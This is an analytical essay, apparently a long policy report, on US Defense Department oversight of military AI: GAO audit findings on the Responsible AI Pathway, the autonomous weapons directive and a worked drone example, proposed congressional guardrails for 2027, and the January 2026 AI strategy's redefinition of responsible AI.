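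Six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said theirs had not. These answers do not measure how dangerous each project is. Every target-recognition system has some risk in use, if only because an enemy will try to fool it, so the offices that identified risks probably looked harder. The answers also do not show whether the other four offices had looked and found nothing or had not yet looked.

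Other answers were more favourable to the Department. All ten components had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to the system they described. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had taken steps towards specific oversight activities. Eisner reports that most respondents had taken "at least initial steps" on the six tenets. There was more progress on creating committees than on changing what engineers must build, which is roughly what one would expect midway through a plan.

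GAO warned against generalising from these ten cases to the rest of the Department, which had 378 known uses of AI and, officials thought, probably more. Four of the ten lacked requirements based on the tenets, which shows that the plan had not reached every project by the summer of 2025, but not that 40 per cent of the Department's AI lacks such requirements. The answers are also what officials reported about their own projects, and they do not measure how well the software works.

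The respondents answered the survey before Hegseth issued his AI strategy in January 2026, so the strategy cannot have caused the weak answers. The answers describe the plan as it stood three years after the Department published it, by which time leaders of both parties had overseen it.

GAO also found that the Responsible AI Working Council, the Department-wide forum for people doing this work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. AI office officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had problems that collaboration could have helped with. Bot Mutiny reports that Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their tasks under the Pathway, and that the Air Force struggled to learn from other components while building its own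 oversight structure.

The council has met again since then, but it had no charter defining its members' roles or how often they should meet. GAO concluded that the council "is at risk of lapsing again".

The Responsible AI Division was also understaffed. A 2023 memorandum had authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026. AI office records from April 2026 listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as incomplete, almost four years after its publication.

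The remaining 35 lines amount to about 55 per cent of the plan. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with targets it attributes to the Department's management plan: 56 per cent complete by the 2024 fiscal year, 76 per cent by 2025 and 84 per cent by 2026. If those targets are right, the Department in April 2026 was still one task short of its 2024 target. The percentage is a crude measure, though, because appointing a lead official counts as much as a new way of testing. Bureaucracy Times adds that the AI office tracked finished tasks but had no metrics for whether Responsible AI was being put into practice.

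GAO recommended that the Department give the council a charter and address the division's need for staff. The Department agreed to both recommendations in an email. A GAO representative told Eisner that it had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication, and the Department gave Eisner no date for completing them. In January, Hegseth had told an audience at SpaceX that staffing and committee cycles lasting months or years were "unacceptable", which suggests that he saw bodies like the council as a source of delay.

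### Problems that auditors had already reported

The Department has had difficulty counting its AI projects for years. In 2020 its Inspector General recommended that it track them better and adopt a formal strategy for components to collaborate on similar projects. In March 2022, GAO called for a better inventory process and better guidance on collaboration. The uncertain figure of 378 and the lapse of the council suggest that both problems remain.

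In the same 2022 audit, GAO found that the Department's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources they needed or the risks of adopting AI. The Department had more success with this complaint, which it could address by revising documents. It wrote principles from GAO's accountability framework into its 2023 AI strategy and the accompanying guidance, and GAO accepted that these changes met the intent of its recommendation.

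Staffing has proved harder. GAO reported in December 2023 that the Department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, so it could not know how many AI staff it had or how many more it needed. GAO recommended that the Department set a timeline for completing this work. The Department partially agreed, and in August 2024 it said it planned to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026 but would need more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. The earlier recommendations on collaboration and the workforce were still open in May 2026, and GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry them out.

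Purchasing has a similar problem. USNI News' *GAO Report on DOD Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2023) reproduces an audit in which GAO asked 13 companies how they buy AI successfully and called for Department-wide guidance. Nearly three years later, GAO reported that the Department had failed to collect lessons from its AI purchases. Without those lessons, each new buyer has less experience to draw on.

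### Too few people or too little force?

Officials most often cite a lack of staff as the explanation. They told GAO that better access to experts, or to colleagues who know the guidelines, would help them apply Responsible AI. Johnson's keynote also lists "AI Assurance Workforce Gaps" among the conditions facing anyone who must show that military AI is trustworthy. The council's lapse fits this explanation well, because the officials who should have organised its meetings were doing other useful work.

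Deputy Secretary Feinberg placed the AI office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering on 14 August 2025, the day GAO's survey closed. AI office officials later told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the restructuring continued.

The move reversed an earlier decision to raise the office within the Department. The Department's first AI centre began in 2018 under the Chief Information Officer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Hicks created its successor in December 2021 to report directly to the Deputy Secretary, and later said that this was meant to produce an "empowered" AI chief. Feinberg's memorandum justified lowering the office again by saying that putting AI research, engineering and deployment under one official would integrate them more closely, speed up delivery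 and make clearer who was responsible for funding important AI platforms over the long term.

Lieutenant General Shanahan, who had led the first AI centre, thought that whatever Feinberg intended, the armed forces would conclude that "This isn't a priority." The Congressional Research Service calls the change "an effective demotion". It also cites the Defense Innovation Unit, which once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly said that this arrangement had "impeded its influence", and Congress eventually required by law that the unit's director report directly to the Secretary.

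Feinberg's argument is plausible for engineering, since people who build AI platforms probably benefit from being close to researchers. It is weaker for Responsible AI, where staff in a small division have to persuade the Army or the Navy to spend money on tests and monitoring. Their requests now have to pass through an under secretary whose main task is to deliver technology quickly. The move cannot explain the gap in the council's meetings, because the council had stopped meeting months earlier and resumed the month of the move.

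The size of the Responsible AI Division also explains less than it seems to. With 378 known uses of AI, each of its three staff would have had 126 to oversee, and filling all ten posts would only have cut that to about 38. The division was never large enough to supervise projects one by one, and the Pathway did not require it to. The Pathway relied on the components to do the work, so its success depended largely on whether they had a reason to do it.

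They had little formal reason to follow the tenets. Czyz told Eisner that the 2021 document is only a memo and "not a department instruction", which would set out standing procedures that staff must follow. She explained that Department officials understood the tenets to be important, but not to be rules. This seems to me the better explanation of why four systems had no matching requirement. An engineer may need an expert's help to choose a limit on false alerts, but not to notice that the requirements contain nothing about monitoring.

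The two explanations are connected, because busy people do required work first. For example, the council's organisers were short of time, and because no charter required meetings, they could stop holding them without breaking any rule. The vacant posts can be read the same way. The Department authorised ten in 2023 and had three years to fill them. Some AI specialists surely preferred what companies pay, but AI office officials cited the restructuring as the reason they did not expect to fill the vacancies.

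Requiring teams to complete the toolkit's assessment could produce a great deal of paperwork, especially if too few people were qualified to read it, and software for scheduling repairs does not need the same scrutiny as software for choosing targets. These are good reasons to keep most of the toolkit voluntary, but the Department could still make a few parts compulsory for systems that help to choose targets. It could, for instance, require each of these systems to have a written limit on errors, a plan for monitoring and a named official able to withdraw it.

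Johnson also identifies a problem that neither more staff nor a stricter rule would solve, the "nascency of alignment tradecraft and testing". The toolkit aims to align projects with the principles and with good practice, which a reviewer can check by reading a file. Checking whether a model will do what its commander intends in a situation that nobody anticipated is much harder, and the methods for it are still immature. This difficulty matters less for the faults GAO found, because engineers have for decades had methods for identifying a system's risks and deciding who will monitor it.

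GAO's two recommendations would strengthen the council and the division but would not make the tenets compulsory. The Department could make the most important tenets compulsory by issuing them as an instruction. However, the Barrier Removal Board could waive that instruction, and Hegseth has ordered the AI office to align existing guidance with his strategy.

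## The autonomous weapons directive and the attempts in Congress to make it law

Weapons are the main exception to the Department's voluntary approach. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and it binds every part of the Department. Hicks approved a new version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who had led the working group that drafted the original, described the new version in *NOTEWORTHY* as the first major update since 2012. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Both descriptions are fair, because the revision added material on AI and a new oversight group but kept the central rule. Neither version bans any particular weapon.

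On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Secretary 90 days to revise the directive again and requires a review every year after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). Within days, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Department would protect troops and allies if the new text shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement (Gallego, 2026). It is unclear whether the Department met the 3 September deadline, so the January 2023 text is the latest confirmed version.

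### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of tanks, for example, counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank doesn't. Missiles that an operator sends after four chosen tanks at a crossroads are therefore semi-autonomous. The same missiles are autonomous if the operator releases them to find and attack any tank of that model.

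Homing missiles that find their target after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it very likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on how people use the missile as well as on its software.

The directive leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon, such as Maven. CSIS argues that the Department should update its definitions to treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive applies only to the Department, so it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or the police and border forces.

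### Judgement, testing and review

The directive says every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. It added that judgement does not require manual control. People have to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they may not have to approve each target.

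Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify what the phrase means. The Department has a reason for keeping it loose. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, while a drone may search for targets over a town for an hour. A fixed rule strict enough for the drone could prevent the crew from stopping the missile in time. This is a reason to have several standards, but it does not explain why the directive defines none.

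The directive's other requirements are more specific. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the weapon will take, which are left to the operator, and how to switch functions on and off. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the safety features still work. These measures should give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, but the directive does not set a numerical threshold for it.

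Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for human judgement and keeps attacks within set limits; a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist |
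| Before fielding | The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman | Tests have shown that the weapon works as intended; training and doctrine are ready; lawyers have finished their review |

A modified weapon goes through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

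Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. So are operator-supervised weapons that fire only at objects and defend a base, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, as are autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The exemptions make sense for a gun that shoots down missiles, because missiles carry no people. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on judgement and testing.

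The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review. In the legal review, military lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a lawful target. They assess the weapon in its intended use, not any particular attack. A drone that passes can still be used later in an unlawful strike that kills too many civilians, so the commander needs legal advice again at the time of the strike.

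The public cannot tell how demanding the senior review is. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore do not know how many weapons have gone through the review or whether the officials have ever turned one down.

### Twelve drones and a box on a map

Suppose the Army wants twelve armed drones to search for rocket launchers together. A commander marks an area of eight kilometres by five on the map, sets a forty-minute limit and authorises attacks on launchers only. The drones divide the area among themselves, and each attacks any launcher it recognises.

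The group is an autonomous weapon system because the commander has chosen a type of target rather than particular launchers. No exemption applies, since the drones are hunting rather than defending anything. The Army must therefore get approval before formal development begins.

The three officials should ask how a drone will determine whether it is inside the box when the enemy jams satellite navigation. If it then estimates its position from its speed and heading, with an error of up to 1 per cent of the distance flown, it could be 300 metres from its calculated position after thirty kilometres. A sound design would make it stay at least that far inside the boundary and break off if the error grew too large. Without that margin, it could attack a vehicle on a road outside the box and log the vehicle as inside.

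The testers face a harder problem, because even a perfect test record can leave a substantial risk of wrongful attacks. Suppose they fly 300 independent sorties, each with a single drone, and see no wrongful attack. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. But with twelve drones on each mission, a 1 per cent rate would mean a wrongful attack about every eight missions. The enemy will also try things that the testers did not. The directive has the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which should include deciding whether 300 sorties are enough.

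The commander uses her judgement again when she draws the box. She should know which roads the refugees are using, and shrink the box or shorten the forty minutes if civilians are likely to move through it. A lawyer may advise her. An operator then launches the drones and, while the radio link holds, watches their reports and can call them off. Nobody has to look at each launcher before a drone attacks it.

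A drone would plainly have failed if it hit a crane lorry, strayed from the box or went on attacking after forty minutes. The directive's term for such a result is an "unintended engagement", which also covers civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A drone that can't stay within its limits must break off if jamming prevents it from asking the operator for more input. But losing the radio link does not by itself oblige an autonomous weapon to stop, and a drone that can still determine its position and the time may keep hunting for targets.

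A less obvious case is a launcher parked against an apartment building. The drone correctly recognises the launcher and strikes it within the permitted area and time, but the strike kills six people in the building. If the harm was excessive or the commander would not have accepted it, the strike was a failure, even though every measurement the drone recorded would indicate success. Testers would find the problem only if their tests included apartment buildings.

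### Judgement, control or command

Many campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control" instead. The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. Definitions vary, but most require a person who understands the target and its surroundings well enough to decide on the attack and can stop the weapon in time. A 2026 proposal uses a newer and less settled phrase, "meaningful human command". This would most naturally mean that a commander sets the purpose and limits of a mission, understands what the weapon is likely to do, and answers for the result.

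| Standard | Would it allow the twelve drones? | Something it would forbid that another standard could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgement | Yes, if they pass testing and review | Controls that trained operators cannot understand, even when a commander has set the limits and accepted responsibility |
| Meaningful human control | Probably only if an operator can see each target and cancel the attack | Drones that go on hunting out of contact, inside limits that a commander has set |
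| Meaningful human command | Yes, if the commander understands them and has set the limits | An operator who approves targets one by one when no commander has set a purpose or limits for the mission |

The practical dispute is mostly about drones that have lost contact. Supporters of control argue that nobody can then correct a drone's mistake. A military planner would answer that the enemy will jam the link whenever it can, so a drone that must stop when jammed will be useless where the Army most needs it.

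Each standard can also become a formality. An operator who has to approve sixty targets in an hour has one minute for each, and may soon approve whatever the software suggests. A commander who is formally responsible for hundreds of missions may know little about any of them. "Appropriate" judgement has a different weakness, because the Department decides both what is appropriate and whether it has complied.

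### What Congress has passed so far

Congress has dealt with the directive mainly through the defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets defence policy and approves spending levels. So far it has mostly asked for information. Besides the notices of changes and waivers, the Department must, under the act for fiscal 2025, send Congress yearly reports on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

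The act for fiscal 2026 goes further into AI and gives the subject its own subtitle, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) sets out. The Institute for Law & AI singles out five provisions:

- a steering committee to study where AI is heading and what that means for the Department
- a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models
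- "digital sandboxes", meaning isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI
- physical and cyber security requirements for the AI that the Department buys
- the provision on waivers for autonomous weapons

These could improve how the Department chooses and secures its models, but none of the five forbids a type of weapon or a use of AI.

### The guardrails proposed for 2027

In 2026 several members of Congress proposed limits on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) attributes their interest to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy. The Department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic had already brought autonomous weapons into the news. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as a relatively obscure document suddenly at the centre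 of an argument in Washington.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main content | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's guardrails | Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with parts of a bill by Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam (all Democrats) | Puts the directive's review into law and adds limits and records | In the defence bill that the committee finished on 10 June |
| House provisions | In the defence bill of Mike Rogers (Republican) and Adam Smith (Democrat) | Tells the Department to update its own policy | Passed by the full House by mid-October |
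| HALO Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Makes a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | Introduced on 8 June and sent to committee |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) | Requires senior approval for all "high-consequence" uses of AI | Introduced on 2 June and sent to committee |

The Senate committee's text would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to send them adequate data and record how it selected its targets. The Department would have to log failures and near misses in a central repository. The text would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill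 would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, attribute that phrase to Kelly.

The bill urges the Department to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, which may help explain why the committee's Republican majority accepted the guardrails into its draft. It leaves unclear whether the twelve drones could lawfully hunt while jammed. If operators must be able to intervene, this might be unlawful, or it might be enough that the operator could intervene before the jamming began.

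Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would bar an uncrewed weapon that loses contact from selecting and attacking anything that an authorised operator has not already selected. It would also tie the Department to the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway as they stood on 1 January 2025, which would protect both from later redefinition. The Department would have to publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect, which would give the public advance notice of a change but no way to stop it.

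Gillibrand's bill extends further beyond weapons. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) counts target recommendation as a high-consequence use, so it would cover software like Maven. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman would have to approve each high-consequence application in writing. Congress would normally be told of a new category of use 15 days before its first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The bill also treats AI that selects nuclear targets as high-consequence, and the Arms Control Association describes the bill as banning that use. The Senate committee's text does not ban it.

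Resistance to the guardrails came mainly through a weaker House text. The House Armed Services Committee included a section on updating the Department's policy on autonomous systems, next to one on deploying AI models rapidly. In its version, the committee asks the Department to consider many of the same issues but lets it decide the answers, according to the Arms Control Association. The administration was also pressing for speed, since the June memorandum aims to "responsibly accelerate" military AI. Support for firmer limits continued into the autumn, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include robust ones in the final act.

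Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by 15 October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appeared on 8 December and is apparently the version that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. Whether it keeps the Senate committee's guardrails is uncertain. The guardrails were still proposals at that date, because neither chamber had passed the new text and the President had not signed it.

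### Should the limits be in law?

The best argument for a statute is that the Department can rewrite a directive without asking anyone outside the executive branch. The June memorandum started such a rewrite. If the same rules were in a statute, the Department would have to persuade Congress to change them, members would have to take a public position, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. Congress could also write rules for the CIA, which no Pentagon directive can do, although the four proposals focus on the Department.

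Supporters of executive policy can point to drafting mistakes in the bills, which only Congress could correct once they became law, whereas a Deputy Secretary can correct the directive with a signature. The HALO Act defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention, while the directive uses "select and engage". Because of the "or", the bill's definition, read literally, would cover many ordinary homing missiles, which the same bill elsewhere treats as semi-autonomous. The bill also defines the "designated commander" as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. For the twelve drones, that might be a distant general rather than the officer who drew the box.

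The argument about speed is weaker than it sounds, because Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year and the President has now put the directive on a yearly cycle too. The argument about expertise is stronger. Engineers and testers know better than legislators how far a drone's navigation drifts, and a number that suits this year's drones may be wrong for the next generation.

A statute would also be hard to enforce. American courts are usually reluctant to judge military operations, so a family whose apartment building was bombed probably could not get a court to decide whether the operator had enough control. Enforcement would fall mainly to the defence committees, which depend on the Department for information. Part of the Senate text requires weapons to comply with "Department of Defense policy", so the Department could change that part of the legal standard by changing its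 policy.

The authorisation act is not an ideal channel for democratic input either. The Senate committee usually writes its bill behind closed doors. The December text also contains a water projects act and a forestry act, and Carter (2026), in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*, values it at $1.15 trillion. A member who thinks the limits on drones are too weak can hardly vote against the whole package for that reason. Still, voters can find out who sponsored the guardrails and ask why if the final act drops them, whereas they have no comparable way to question a revised directive.

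The case for legislation seems strongest for a few rules that should not change with the technology: a person decides on any nuclear launch, a named commander answers for each attack, the weapon keeps records, and Congress hears of a new kind of weapon before its first use. Test thresholds and technical definitions belong in the directive, where officials can correct them. The Senate committee's text comes fairly close to this division. But it would rely on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to establish that weapons work against a real enemy, and the Department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

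## The January 2026 strategy and its new meaning of responsible AI

Hegseth issued three linked memoranda on 9 January 2026 and presented them in his speech at SpaceX three days later. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) treats them as a single agenda for AI, data and innovation at "wartime speed". The six-page memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) requires every part of the Department to become "AI-first". The Department's 2023 strategy had also favoured rapid adoption of commercial models, as Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes, but Hegseth added deadlines, a way to remove obstacles, and a paragraph on the fifth page that gives "responsible AI" a new meaning.

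### Seven projects and a thirty-day clock

Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects" to show the rest of the Department how fast it should move.

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
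| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster simulations, with results feeding back into development and operations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence becomes new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence moves from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Three million staff get leading AI models at all classification levels |
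| Enterprise Agents | Office work | The Department learns how to build and deploy agents for routine tasks |

Each project has one accountable leader, who reports every month to the Deputy Secretary and to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Hegseth wanted first demonstrations within six months. He also gave every service, command and agency 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026) explains that the Department is too federated to change by central command, so a few projects would solve shared problems, such as data access and security approval, and others would copy them.

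The AI office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". That is very fast by the Department's standards. Before software can run on a military network, an official must certify that it is secure. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that this can take 12 to 18 months, and cites a mid-2026 survey in which no decision-maker reported getting approval in under six months.

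Hegseth's answer to such delays is the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly to waive requirements not in statute. His list of possible "blockers" includes test and evaluation as well as contracting and hiring. Michael set up the board, supervises the AI office and receives the monthly reports on speed, so no one in this arrangement is responsible for arguing for slower testing. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy risks trading oversight for speed.

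Those monthly reports focus on how quickly each project deploys its tools and completes a cycle of improvement. The AI office also measures each system's usage and "mission impact", and future funding depends mainly on these results. The office could count mistakes as part of mission impact, but Hegseth did not ask for a measure of errors, and a manager whose budget depends on speed and usage has little reason to volunteer one.

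### The argument from speed

To justify all this, Hegseth wrote that the Department has to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

He does not define alignment. Elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only to describe policies that agree with each other, so he may have meant that offices should act before everyone has signed off. But in a strategy about AI models, many readers will take imperfect alignment in the AI researchers' sense, as a model that does not quite do what people intend. The argument should be tested on that reading, because officials could use it to justify fielding such a model.

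The comparison holds only if three things are true. Military AI must be a race in which being early brings a real advantage. The American lead must be small enough that delay would lose it. And the Department must be able to correct the errors caused by haste without unacceptable losses.

The case for racing to adopt AI is fairly strong. Commercial models improve every few months, so an army that needs two years to approve one will always be using old software. Armed forces also learn by using a technology, so those that start earlier learn more. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said, according to GovCIO Media. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks the United States could leapfrog China by more quickly learning and replacing what fails, without matching China's state mobilisation.

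The purpose of the race is less clear. Kane and Chaudhry think the advantage goes to the armed forces that integrate AI most broadly, not those that field the newest model first. If they are right, training and data matter more than the 30-day rule. In a debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team argued that winning a race is not a strategy unless governance and supply chains support it. Belief in a race can also sustain itself. According to Lawfare, commanders prepare for the worst case, so uncertainty about what AI can do makes them want it sooner.

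Hegseth told the armed forces to "build on" their lead but gave no measure of it. The size of the lead probably varies by technology. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* cites a New York Times report that China's autonomous drones had alarmed the Pentagon, which judged that it was behind. If so, the Pentagon has no lead in drones to protect and good reason to hurry with them. But putting a new chat model on GenAI.mil within 30 days would not fix a shortage of drones. The administration has also accused groups in China of industrial-scale efforts to "distil" American models, which means training a new model on another's answers. Better security would do more to prevent distillation than faster deployment would.

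The strategy's weakest premise is that the Department of Defense can correct its errors. Hegseth wanted projects in which "failure accelerates learning" and operators give feedback within days. This is a sensible way to improve software for travel claims, because a mistake wastes someone's afternoon and users will report it. Field use also exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. The Department says GenAI.mil has cut many tasks from months to days, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* makes a good case for using AI to draft contracts and predict maintenance problems.

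Targeting is different because a later correction cannot undo a wrongful strike. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. At that pace, if a new model misidentified one more target in every hundred and analysts caught half of these extra errors, there would be five additional wrongful strikes a day. If the Department needed two weeks to notice the problem, it would have made 70 such strikes before it could send out a correction.

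In tests in 2024, Maven identified 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has since narrowed. They recall that in 2003 Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust them. This is a good warning about trust but a poor argument for relying on testing alone, because Patriot had been tested for decades and its crews still needed a way to question its output.

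India's experience is more mixed. It deployed an AI air-defence network called Akashteer in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures for using it. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* says this gave India a short-term advantage but notes that doctrine fell behind.

Much of the Department's delay comes from security certification, which tests whether software endangers the network that hosts it. The comparison also rests on the assumption that checks on a model's behaviour are what cause the delay. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up certification by granting provisional approval and then monitoring the software, but they would keep a separate test of whether the model does what its supplier claims. Although Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for stricter rules, the two call the removal of many old barriers "long overdue".

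A better rule than Hegseth's would weigh the disadvantages of a month's delay against the harm that a month of testing is likely to prevent. Under that rule, the military would usually deploy software for drafting memos immediately, but would often test software that recommends targets first. A commander under attack with nothing better available might still reasonably decide to use the targeting software untested.

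### Truthful, lawful and free of "tuning"

Hegseth headed his paragraph on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He wrote that the Department must not use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that stops them from giving objectively truthful answers, and he associated such tuning with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He ordered the AI office to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and to make them a primary criterion for buying models. He also required models free of supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and gave the Department 180 days to include an "any lawful use" clause in contracts for AI services. That clause was soon central to the Department's dispute with Anthropic.

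He was more direct in his speech, declaring, "Gone are the days of equitable AI," according to Air University. He said responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities" employed securely and within the laws that govern the Department.

Objectivity is a sound aim, because an intelligence analyst needs accurate facts even when they are unwelcome, and a model with answers slanted to suit its maker's politics is a bad tool. But the memorandum does not define objectivity, and some kinds of answer are much easier to test than others. If a model gives the range of a missile, a tester can look it up. If it forecasts what an enemy will do, a tester can compare its stated confidence with the results of many forecasts. But a tester has no fact to score a ranking of two targets against, because the right order depends on what the commander wants and how much civilian harm is acceptable.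 A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity means for "recommending targeting priorities".

A ban based on "tuning" would also be difficult to apply, because companies train every commercial chat model to answer in some ways and not others, which is how it learns to follow instructions. Officials would have to decide which parts of that training are ideological. Hegseth said the Department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars", which suggests he objected to some refusals as well as to political slant. A contract clause can remove a supplier's written restrictions, but a model may still refuse a request because of how the supplier trained it.

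The new definition is clearer than the old principles about whose intentions count. Under it, a responsible model serves the Department's users within the law. The supplier's values should not limit the model, and the public's values influence it only through the laws that Congress has passed.

### The five principles after January

Hegseth neither mentioned the AI Ethical Principles in the memorandum nor withdrew them. President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), restored some of the same ideas in different words. It requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

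| Principle of 2020 | Hegseth's strategy and speech | Where the duty stands now |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | No mention of judgement and care; each lead project has one accountable leader | Survives: the weapons directive requires human judgement, and the June memorandum makes commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy |
| Equitable | Rejected by name in the speech | Lapsed as a goal of the leadership, though the memorandum does not formally cancel it |
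| Traceable | Suppliers must document interfaces so that other companies can connect to a system | Unclear: documentation of this kind does not explain how a model reached an answer |
| Reliable | Test and evaluation appear among the possible "blockers" | Partly restored in June, with an order for standard testing methods; the duty to define a system's uses is unclear |
| Governable | No mention of switching a system off | Partly restored in June as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action" |

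Dropping "equitable" matters more than the argument about DEI suggests. The 2020 principle concerned unintended bias, whereas ideological tuning is deliberate. A model with no ideological tuning could still fail more often on one group of people, or on one kind of lorry, because its training data contained too few examples of them. Discrimination law still protects the Department's civilian employees, but it does not require engineers to look for such faults before they deploy a system.

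The principle of reliability requires "explicit, well-defined uses", which suits a system that detects launchers but not a general-purpose model that three million people can use for any purpose. This problem would exist under any Secretary, but the 30-day rule makes it harder to solve because testers have to start again with each new model.

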